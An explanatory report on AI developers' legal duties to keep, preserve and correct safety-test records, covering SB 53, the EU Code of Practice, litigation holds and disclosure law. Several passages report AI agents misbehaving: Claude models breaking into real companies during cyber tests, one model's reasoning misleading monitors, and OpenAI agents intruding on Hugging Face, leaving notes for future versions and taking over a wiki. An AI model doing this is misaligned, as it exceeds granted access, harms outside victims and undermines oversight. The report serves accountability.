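In the earlier example, a second team got past the biological-weapons safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts, although the published claim was 99% protection. Suppose the developer never cites or publishes that result, and no lawsuit is foreseeable.

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a developer can delete a test result that conflicts with its public safety claims. The repealed version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited this if the test was part of an assessment under the developer's safety protocol, but probably not if an engineer had run the test on their own initiative.

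A signatory to the Code can't delete an unfavourable evaluation result about systemic risk. The Code requires the company to record its evaluations and their results, favourable or not, and also to give the AI Office all results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. A finding about medical advice for teenagers would have much weaker protection, because the safety chapter deals only with systemic risks. At most, it would belong in the general technical documentation that the AI Act requires.

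Even a signatory could delete most of the 200 transcripts, because the Code's ten-year retention period covers a detailed description of each evaluation, not every transcript. The company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that matters to understanding the risk. If 30 of the 200 attacks succeeded, there is a 44% chance that five random samples include no successful attack. The AI Office can ask for more samples later, but the Code doesn't set a period for keeping the transcripts.

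The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set a stricter rule for American chemical companies. They must keep records of alleged significant adverse reactions to their products, even if nobody has proved the allegations. They must keep these records for 30 years if the alleged harm is to employees' health and for five years otherwise. None of the AI rules has an equivalent requirement for unproven warnings.

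Audits may narrow the gap indirectly. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, and developers will have to give auditors all reasonably necessary materials, according to Wilson Sonsini. Auditors can read only the records that still exist, but a developer with no test records would have trouble showing that it had followed its framework.

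The FRONTIER Act would introduce similar audits nationally. The version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let developers stop auditors from copying or removing materials, so if a developer later deleted a test record, the audit report might be the only trace of it. The bill would require the report to describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but a line or two about hundreds of tests could meet that requirement.

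### What Anthropic found in its stored transcripts

Some companies keep far more than the rules require. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its stored test transcripts for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents at three organisations. Anthropic identified all of them within two days, and neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

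Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
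- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Test scores would have helped little in finding these cases, because a score records only whether the model found the hidden text. Keeping a sample of transcripts wouldn't have been enough either. If Anthropic had kept a random tenth of them, it would have had a 47% chance of keeping at least one of the six runs, and about a 1 in 300 chance of keeping a run from each of the three incidents.

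The archive also let Anthropic catch an error in its own review. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. It disclosed in a follow-up assessment that one of them recorded a fourth incident, from January. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would no longer have had that record.

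Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. METR can check the search because the transcripts still exist and Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to them.

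The transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude kept stating that its targets were simulated. Its researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that biased reasoning and recklessness played a part, and that its July account relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

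### What a usable record contains

New York's repealed standard, enough detail to replicate the procedure, is a good start, but replication isn't always possible. The company may have withdrawn the model, and an AI model can behave differently each time it runs the same test. An outsider checking an old claim needs to see what actually happened. The record should therefore contain:

- The exact model version, meaning the saved copy that the team tested and not just the product name. Anthropic could restart its models only because it still had the copies.
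- The prompts and tools, including what the model could really reach. In Anthropic's tests the prompt and the network setup contradicted each other, and neither alone would have explained the result.
- The number of attempts, in total and for each prompt.
- The settings: which safeguards were on, how long the model had, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities.
- Full transcripts of every attempt, including the failures.
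- The grading method, with the grader's instructions and version and any corrections that people made.
- Discarded runs, with the reason for discarding each one and the name of whoever decided.
- Dissenting notes from staff, with dates and any reply.

The Code's reporting rules cover much of this list. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, how results compare across versions and settings, and what resources the testers had. The rules don't list discarded runs or dissenting notes, though both may embarrass a company.

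The number of discarded runs can change what a published figure means. Suppose a safeguard fails 2% of the time, and a team tests it in five batches of 200 attempts. Each batch has about a 9% chance of showing one failure or none, so there is a 37% chance that at least one of the five will. A team that published only its best batch could report a failure rate of 0.5% or less, backed by genuine transcripts. An outsider would need the other four batches to discover the problem.

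Excluding a run can be proper, for example after a server crash. To guard against abuse, a company can write down its reasons for exclusion before it sees the scores. It should still keep the excluded runs so that others can judge whether the reasons were sound.

### Personal data in test records

Data-protection law limits how long a company can keep some of these records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. California's privacy law also bars businesses from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary. Neither law sets a number of years, so each company must choose a period it can justify.

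A legal duty to keep a record is a strong defence for keeping the personal data in it, but the GDPR recognises only duties under EU or member-state law. The AI Act's documentation duty therefore qualifies, but the one in SB 53, a California law, doesn't. The Code is voluntary, and its five-year rule for incidents expressly leaves other EU law intact. A signatory that keeps personal data only because of the Code would probably have to show that its interest in safety outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

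The simplest answer is to store test data separately from user data. Testers write most evaluation prompts themselves, often about fictional people and companies, so the transcripts usually contain little personal data. Anthropic runs the cybersecurity evaluations described above on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data. A company that separates its data can keep test transcripts for ten years and still delete users' conversations after, say, 30 days.

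This separation can fail when a test reaches the outside world. The Opus 4.7 runs got into a real company's database, so their transcripts may contain personal data about people who have never dealt with Anthropic. Investigators need the sequence of commands much more than the rows of data, so Anthropic can replace each real value with a consistent code in the working copy and keep the original under restricted access until the investigation ends. The Code similarly requires outside evaluators who come across confidential user data to collect only what is necessary and delete it as soon as the law allows.

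Sometimes the conflicting evidence is a user's conversation. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous medical advice, the best evidence is a record containing a child's health data. Removing the name may not make the record anonymous, because the details of a long conversation can identify someone. The company could instead write and keep an invented prompt that produces the same bad answer. This would show that the model can give such advice, but not that it gave the advice to a real user on a particular date. To prove that, the company would have to keep the conversation itself, with restricted access, a written reason and a date for reviewing whether it still needs the record.

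Dissenting notes contain personal data because they name employees. A company can label each note with the writer's role and store the name separately. If it later has to erase the name, it can keep the objection and its date.

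## Preserving evidence once a dispute is foreseeable

A company can usually delete records on any schedule it likes if no standing rule covers them. But once it can foresee a lawsuit or investigation, United States law requires it to keep the relevant records, including those it could previously have lawfully deleted.

### When the duty begins

In federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, often well before a complaint or subpoena arrives. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen from the facts it had, so a company can't postpone the duty by declining to consider whether a lawsuit is likely.

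The best-known example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), in which a saleswoman sued a bank for sex discrimination. She filed her first official complaint in August 2001, but Judge Shira Scheindlin held that the bank's duty to preserve evidence had begun by April. By then, nearly everyone who worked with her thought she might sue, and colleagues were marking emails about her as legally privileged.

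In *Victor Valley Union High School District* (2023), a California appeals court held that a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable when it is probable or likely to arise from an event. A remote possibility isn't enough, since any large company can expect to be sued by somebody. A plaintiff's duty to preserve evidence tends to start earlier than a defendant's because the plaintiff decides whether to sue.

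A bad internal test result, such as a team getting past a developer's safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts, doesn't usually make a lawsuit foreseeable if nobody outside knows about it and nobody has been hurt. That changes if a user's family writes to say that the model contributed to an injury, or if a regulator asks about the safeguards. A public accusation that the developer broke a particular law, like the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, probably triggers the duty to preserve evidence too, at least for records of the tests in question.

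### Whom the duty binds and what it covers

The duty binds anyone who is, or expects to be, a party to the dispute. Others generally have no duty until they receive a subpoena, but a company must also preserve records that others hold for it if it has the right to get them. An AI developer should therefore write to its cloud provider, and to any outside firm that tested its models by attacking them on its behalf, to ask them to preserve those records.

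The duty can also cover personal accounts. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued OpenAI and Apple in 2025 over ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone. In that case, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) held that a company controls the accounts an executive uses for its business, and required X and xAI to produce relevant emails from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, a judge ordered the production of some employees' direct messages on X, according to the SDNY Blog. OpenAI had argued that California law barred it from asking its staff for access.

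The duty covers only relevant records, and relevance depends on the legal claims. In the Texas case, X and xAI asked for all the records behind Apple's limits on its employees' use of AI chatbots. They argued that Apple had publicly praised the safety of OpenAI's products while restricting them internally. The judge ordered Apple to hand over the policies but not the other records, because the case was about competition and a cautious staff policy doesn't show that Apple misrepresented anything. Those other records might well have been relevant in a consumer-protection case about the same safety claim.

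### Running a litigation hold

Companies meet the duty by issuing a litigation hold, which has six steps.

1. Trigger. Someone with authority decides that the duty has begun and writes down the date and the reasons. At an AI developer, engineers and security staff usually learn of a problem first, so they need a way to reach the lawyers within hours.
2. Custodians, the people likely to have relevant records. For a disputed claim in a system card, they include the testers, the managers who saw the results, the people who wrote and approved the card, and any executive who repeated the claim. A company normally chooses its own custodians, but a court can add others. In the Texas case, the judge added Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, as a likely key decision-maker. He refused to add the chief executive, Tim Cook, because nobody had shown that Cook had unique evidence.
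3. Systems. The company lists every place where those people's records are stored, including evaluation databases, code repositories, chat programs and phones.
4. Automatic deletion. Technical staff switch it off for those people and systems, if possible before the notice goes out.
5. Written notice. It tells custodians what the dispute is about, what to keep and whom to ask. It should also tell them not to discuss the subject on apps that delete messages.
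6. Checks. Lawyers confirm that deletion has really stopped, send reminders, add new custodians and copy the devices of people who leave. In a 2004 ruling in *Zubulake*, Scheindlin held that lawyers must monitor compliance with a hold after issuing it.

A company should also log any evidence lost despite the hold. The Alabama Attorney General told OpenAI to report any loss of relevant documents immediately. For each destroyed document, OpenAI must name the person responsible and give the date, method and reason.

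### Records that an ordinary hold would miss

Agent traces are transcripts of an AI agent's actions. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes for each of the 17,600 actions in the July intrusion, the whole trace would take up less than 2 gigabytes, so a developer could hardly argue that keeping it costs too much. That argument is stronger against keeping every trace from every test, because courts expect preservation to be proportionate to the case.

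Test environments are easier to lose because engineers often build a new one for each run or each day and destroy it afterwards. By the time a lawyer hears about an incident, the network settings that explain it may no longer exist. A developer can avoid this by routinely saving the build files and settings for each run. After an escape, engineers will want to close the gap at once, but they should copy the environment first.

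Teams delete old checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to free up space. The August letter from the Iowa Attorney General and fourteen colleagues covers all materials relating to the unreleased model in the July intrusion, plausibly including the model itself. Keeping a model that has broken into another company is a security risk, so the developer should store it offline and give few people access.

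An OpenAI agent reportedly left notes for future versions of itself in part of the company's infrastructure, where a routine clean-up script could have deleted them. An agent with permission to change files could also delete its own notes or logs. A hold notice has no effect on an agent, so the company has to remove that permission. The letter also quotes a Reuters report that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. The company may have no logs from such a gap to preserve, and failing to create a record doesn't breach the duty to preserve.

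### Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records in federal lawsuits. State courts have their own rules, and federal courts deal with lost paper and physical objects under powers that predate the rule. Rule 37(e) applies only if four conditions are met.

Suppose a developer has a duty to preserve the transcripts of those 200 attempts, but a server deletes them after 60 days because nobody changed the setting.

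- The developer should have preserved the records for the lawsuit. This is true here, because the duty had begun and the transcripts were relevant.
- The records are lost. If the testers still had copies on their laptops, the rule wouldn't apply.
- They disappeared because the developer failed to take reasonable steps. Forgetting a known deletion setting is a typical failure, whereas a flood at a well-run data centre isn't. The rule doesn't demand perfection.
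- Nothing can restore or replace them. An outside testing firm might have a full set. The developer could also run the same prompts again on the saved model, but the new transcripts would differ and wouldn't show what its staff had read at the time.

If all four conditions are met, the sanction depends on what else the court finds.

| Finding | What the court may do |
| --- | --- |
| Neither harm to the other side's case nor intent | Nothing under this rule |
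| Prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure it, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or barring the developer from citing its 99% figure |
| Intent to deprive the other side of the records | Presume that the records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party that lost them |

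Even gross carelessness can't justify the sanctions in the last row, so the rule is weak against a company that merely runs a poor archive. The other side must also argue that it was harmed by losing documents it has never seen, although the rule lets the judge decide who has to prove the harm.

Courts impose the heaviest sanctions when a party clearly intended to destroy evidence. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a self-driving car company accused of stealing trade secrets left a 90-day email deletion setting running during the lawsuit. Its chief executive also introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff to use it. The judge ended the case in WeRide's favour.

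### Google's deleted chats

Google's internal chat program used to delete one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. After Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store, Google placed about 360 employees under a legal hold. It let each of them decide which chats to keep, although it could have turned off deletion for all of them. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps and had intended to keep the chats out of the lawsuit. At the trial that December, he told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

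Two other federal judges criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction. Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, said a sanction wouldn't change his conclusion. He warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so "at its own peril". Leonie Brinkema took a similar view in the 2025 case about Google's advertising technology. Both judges were deciding without a jury and already had enough evidence against Google. A presumption about the missing chats would therefore have added little, and the deletion harmed Google most in the case that went to a jury.

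AI developers now use similar auto-delete settings on many internal tools, and after the Google rulings they have little excuse for leaving those settings on during a legal hold. In January 2024 the FTC and the US Justice Department updated the standard wording of their preservation letters to cover disappearing messages.

### xAI and disappearing messages

In a brief filed on 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence in the Texas case. The brief relied mainly on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer (CFO), who worked there from April to July 2025, the months before the suit. According to the declaration, senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and later on X's own service, XChat. Musk set his messages with the CFO to disappear within a week, and executives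 used shorter settings for more sensitive subjects. The CFO couldn't recall getting a preservation notice, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

The witness now works for OpenAI, so a court would treat the account with some caution. The account is strongest on what people at xAI did, which the witness saw directly. The witness inferred from dealings with Musk that he chose short settings to make sure messages weren't preserved, and Rule 37(e)'s harshest sanctions would depend on that inference.

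OpenAI's starting date is also open to challenge. The company argued that the duty to preserve began as early as 10 June 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies, but a threat to ban devices isn't a threat to sue. The better argument is that xAI must have been preparing its suit for some time before filing it on 25 August 2025, and Musk had publicly promised "immediate legal action" two weeks earlier. Messages from summer 2025 are therefore much more likely to fall within the duty than messages from 2024.

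When OpenAI asked xAI and X to admit that their executives had used disappearing-message apps for relevant messages, the companies denied the request, saying they weren't currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI pointed out that nobody would be aware of messages that had already disappeared. It asked the court to stop the companies from using the apps for business and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector, leaving further sanctions for later.

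The May order gave X and xAI until 3 June to finish producing XChat and text messages, and made no finding that they had destroyed anything. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, which lists rulings up to mid-May, also shows no decision on the accusation. On 29 May OpenAI told the court that it had received ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026).

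X replied that Musk isn't a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). It said OpenAI should ask Tesla and SpaceX for their emails directly. The trial judge, Mark Pittman, upheld the order anyway, 9to5Mac reported. The trial is due to start on 15 March 2027 with OpenAI as the only remaining defendant, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

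### ChatGPT's output logs

A court's preservation order can also override a company's promises to delete user data. In the copyright litigation brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, and data that privacy laws would have required it to delete. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations.

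Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end it, and Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs stopped on 26 September, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and new logs from accounts the publishers had flagged.

For more than four months, then, when people deleted a conversation about their health or marriage, it wasn't actually erased. Most of these people had nothing to do with the dispute. Removing names and addresses wouldn't have fully solved the privacy problem. In a later argument about handing ChatGPT conversations to the publishers, OpenAI (2025) said that its process for removing identifying details wasn't designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone.

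The flagged-account arrangement could have come much earlier, and it is a better approach for safety disputes. If parents say that ChatGPT gave their child dangerous advice, OpenAI can preserve that child's account and the records of the model version involved without keeping everyone else's conversations.

### Destroying records as a crime

Section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with intent to impede a federal investigation. Both the company and individual employees can face charges, and the maximum prison sentence is 20 years. Congress passed the section in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

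A person can commit the crime before an investigation begins, because the section also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. For example, an engineer could commit it by rewriting a log because the FBI might ask for it. Switching on automatic deletion to get rid of evidence could also qualify, but forgetting to switch it off isn't enough.

Section 1519 protects matters within the jurisdiction of federal departments and agencies. A state attorney general's inquiry is not such a matter by itself, though states have their own laws against tampering with evidence. The attorneys general say that Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to the FBI, a federal agency, before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

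### When the duty began in the July 2026 case

According to the August letter, OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to preserve the listed records. The list included internal reviews of the intrusion and public statements about it, so it should cover drafts of OpenAI's announcement. The letter came with no court order, but OpenAI already had a duty to preserve much of this material.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Probable effect on OpenAI's duty |
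| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Models under test have reached the open internet | None, unless staff knew of harm to someone outside |
| 1 and 12 June | Florida sues; 42 states serve a subpoena | A duty to keep records about ChatGPT's safety and the other subjects in those cases |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Begins now if OpenAI had reason to suspect its own agent |
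| By 21 July | OpenAI identifies its models as the source and announces it | Begins now at the latest |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general send their letter | Confirms the duty and spells out the categories |
| 20 August | Alabama issues its subpoena | Adds a formal instruction to preserve and report losses |

The June entries matter because the states were already looking at some of the same files. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the 42-state subpoena covered "deep learning models" and company policies, among many other subjects. Records of how OpenAI tested its released models may therefore have been under a legal hold a month before the intrusion, but records of a cyberattack test on an unreleased model probably weren't.

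For the intrusion itself, the duty to preserve evidence most likely began when OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own agent. A company that learns its software has broken into another company's systems can expect a lawsuit, an investigation or both. OpenAI's staff made that connection no later than 21 July, and the duty applied even if the legal department hadn't yet heard about it. An opponent could argue for 16 July, because OpenAI was running cyberattack tests at the time and an internal team had seen models reach the internet in May. The internal messages from those five days would settle which date is right. OpenAI was asked, in a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), when and how it first learned of the incident, and whether that was before or after Hugging Face detected it.

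A delay of a few days in suspending deletion can determine which evidence survives. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer in OpenAI's position deletes agent traces after 14 days. If it suspends deletion on 21 July, it keeps all traces recorded since 7 July. If it waits for the letter of 3 August, it keeps only those recorded since 20 July and loses every trace of an attack that the victim had made public on 16 July.

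A duty to preserve that began on either date would have come too late for the traces from 26 May, which the developer would have deleted in early June. If no dispute was foreseeable then, deleting them broke no duty to preserve, even though they would have been some of the most important evidence in the case. OpenAI still had some record of the May sighting, since its August report described it.

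## Correcting the public claim

Preserving a bad test result does not correct the published claim. In the running example, a developer states in its system card that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, and an internal team has since bypassed them in 30 of 200 attempts. What the developer must do about the claim depends on whether it was already false when the card came out.

If a developer learns that its public safety claim was wrong from the start, it may have a duty to correct the claim. If the claim was true at first and later events made it false, the developer has to act only if the law recognises a duty to update, which American courts accept less readily.

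If the team's 30 successes came from methods that outsiders already knew at release but the first testers hadn't tried, the 99% figure was wrong about "attacks" from the beginning. If someone invented the methods a month later, the figure was right at first and then went out of date. The developer therefore needs to establish when the attack method became known, as well as when the test was run.

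| Body of law | Claim was false when made | Later events made it false | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud rules | Correct it | Update it only in some federal courts, and mainly if it was a forecast | Within a reasonable time |
| Consumer-protection law | Stop making it | Stop making it | Before the next use |
| Negligence law in many states | Warn users of a substantial risk | The same | When a reasonable seller would |
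| Misrepresentation law in business deals | Tell the other side | The same | Before the deal closes |
| SB 53 | Arguably, publish an accurate report | No express duty | No date |
| EU Code of Practice | Update the report to the AI Office | The same | Within a "reasonable" time |

### What the older laws require

The clearest American ruling against a duty to update public statements is *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001). Abbott, a maker of drugs and medical tests, filed its annual report on 9 March 1999. Eight days later the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening severe consequences over quality control. Abbott said nothing publicly about the letter for months, and that November it agreed to pay $100 million and stop selling 125 products. Investors sued, and a federal appeals court in Chicago held that Abbott had no duty to correct or update the report, because nothing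 in it was wrong when it was filed. The judges added that American securities law does not require continuous disclosure.

Appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia accept a narrow duty to update, mostly for forecasts and plans. In a 1997 case, the Philadelphia court let investors sue Quaker Oats, which had published a target for its debt and then negotiated a purchase that would push its debt far above it. A dated test score isn't a forecast, so even these courts would probably not require a developer to update one. They seem more likely to require an update to a promise to keep a certain safeguard in place, because such a promise is more like Quaker's target.

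The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, advised in 2008 that old material on a company's website doesn't count as newly published merely because people can still read it. It also advised companies to date a page and move it to a separate section if readers might not realise that it describes the past. Under that advice, a dated system card is fairly safe, but a company takes more risk with an undated safety page that promises 99% protection in the present tense.

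Consumer law protects old claims less, because a company needs a reasonable basis each time it uses one. A company can usually comply by dropping the claim without explanation, but regulators can also order corrective advertising. For about 50 years, the makers of Listerine mouthwash advertised that it prevented colds, which it doesn't. In 1975 the FTC ordered the company to admit this in its next $10 million of advertising, because people would go on believing the claim after the advertisements stopped. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1977.

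Negligence law can require a company to warn people even if it never made a public safety claim. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law many courts follow, set out the test in 1998. A seller must warn customers after a sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people affected, and can reach them effectively, and if the risk is great enough to justify the effort. An AI developer can notify every user overnight, so it can easily meet the middle two conditions. This test is probably the best basis in American law for requiring a warning that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous medical advice. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product", although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

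Business customers have a further protection during negotiations. If a developer tells a hospital that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, and learns before the hospital signs that the figure is wrong, the developer generally has to tell the hospital, even if the figure was right at first.

### SB 53's fixed moments

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model and within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework. Between those events, the law imposes no duty to publish anything new and no express duty to correct an old system card.

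A developer whose card came out in March could therefore learn of the 30 successes in May and release its next model in November without reporting them, because the November report has to cover only the new model. Fixing the problem might not require an earlier report either, because the Act doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides. A developer could reasonably say that a better filter changes the product around the model, not the model itself.

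Oddly, under the 30-day rule, a developer that tightens its framework in response to the finding must publish and justify the change, while one that leaves its framework alone publishes nothing.

The legislature considered later information, at least for incidents, by providing that a developer that learns more after reporting one "may file an amended report". It also encouraged disclosures beyond the minimum without requiring them. Because the legislature made updating optional, a court is unlikely to read a general duty to update into the law.

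SB 53 requires a summary of the test results, so a developer whose system card gave a wrong summary when it was published arguably still hasn't supplied one. The good-faith exemption doesn't cover failure to supply the summary. If the developer also promised in its framework to revise its system cards, it has to keep that promise because it must comply with its framework.

New York's law follows the same pattern as California's SB 53, but it also lets New York's AI office add publication requirements, a power SB 53 gives no California agency.

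### The Code's Model Reports

Each signatory to the EU Code of Practice writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining among other things why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". They should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time after the Signatory becomes aware" of those grounds.

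The listed examples include serious incidents, near misses, material changes in how people use the model, and new evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old tests. The 30 successes would almost certainly qualify whether the attack was new or the first testers had overlooked it, so the American distinction between correcting and updating wouldn't matter. Incidents involving "a similar model" count too, so a developer might have to revise its report on a released model because of what an unreleased one did in testing.

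If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Signatories must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month.

The deadline for updating is vague partly because an update takes a lot of work. The signatory has to repeat the full risk assessment, decide again whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and reassess. The only firm deadline is five business days to give the AI Office access, and it starts when the signatory approves the update internally, so slow approval delays it.

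The public may still never see the correction, because the Code's narrow rule on public summaries also applies to updates. People could keep relying on the 99% figure after the AI Office has received the correction.

### Companies that sell shares

Securities law makes a company restate its risks on a schedule, which SB 53 doesn't do. A listed American company must file a report every quarter and disclose material changes to the risks it has described. This requirement limits the comparison made by the law firm Akerman, which describes Illinois's frontier AI law as "loosely analogous" to federal securities law. Like SB 53, the Illinois law requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

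Two of the three best-known American developers that sell mainly AI now belong to that system. Anthropic listed in mid-November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*, which puts the proceeds at $107 billion; Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts them at $81 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. OpenAI filed confidentially with the SEC the same month but is still private (NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026)). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is raising up to $20 billion privately in the meantime (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)).

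Under Section 11, investors suing over a company's registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or was careless, only that the document was materially wrong or incomplete on the date it took effect. SEC rules require the document to describe the main risks of investing. If OpenAI learns in early 2027 that a central safety claim in its draft is wrong, it has to amend the draft before it sells shares. Anthropic's registration statement has already taken effect, so the company would disclose a later finding in its next periodic report if the finding materially changed the risks.

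Companies often get into trouble by describing a risk as something that "could" happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing it would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let investors sue, even though Google had fixed the bug before Alphabet filed the reports.

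The same court ruled similarly in 2023 about Facebook, which had warned that misuse of its data "could" harm the business when the firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling. The Sixth Circuit, based in Cincinnati, took a different view in 2015, reasoning that readers take risk factors as warnings about the future, not reports on the present.

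After 2026, a developer whose agents have broken into other companies' systems shouldn't write in a disclosure document that they "may" do so. The developer runs more risk from an incident it has found and is still investigating when the document takes effect than from publicly known intrusions, which investors can read about elsewhere.

### Choosing how to correct

A developer that decides to correct a public safety claim can withdraw it, narrow it, publish the conflicting finding in full, or publish a summary without the details that would help attackers.

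Withdrawing the claim is the quickest correction, and the company can do it while still checking whether the conflicting finding is real. But withdrawal doesn't reach people who have already relied on the claim, and removing it without explanation may look like concealment. The company should put a dated note in the claim's place and keep the old version, which may be evidence.

A developer can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, such as the dated "990 of 1,000 attempts" wording. If it publishes only that wording while knowing about the second test, it risks telling a half-truth.

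Full publication lets outsiders check the result and lets other developers test their own models for the same weakness. It also gives everyone the working prompts. For a biological-weapons safeguard, that risk is too great until the developer has fixed the problem, and perhaps afterwards if other companies' models share it.

A summary could report that stronger attack methods succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts in later tests, give the date and model version, and leave out the prompts. SB 53 already permits such redactions in the documents it requires. Outsiders would have to trust the figures, and attackers would learn that repeated attempts can succeed. But a business customer would learn that it needs its own filters, which had seemed unnecessary given the 99% figure.

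In this example, the developer should withdraw the present-tense sentence at once, spend a few days reading the 30 transcripts, and then publish the summary next to the original figure in the system card. It should also write directly to business customers, who may not reread a system card after choosing a model.

### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and left roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported in September that company officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it (CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A familiar failure can still show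 that a claim about safeguards is wrong, even though novelty is a sensible test for a research paper.

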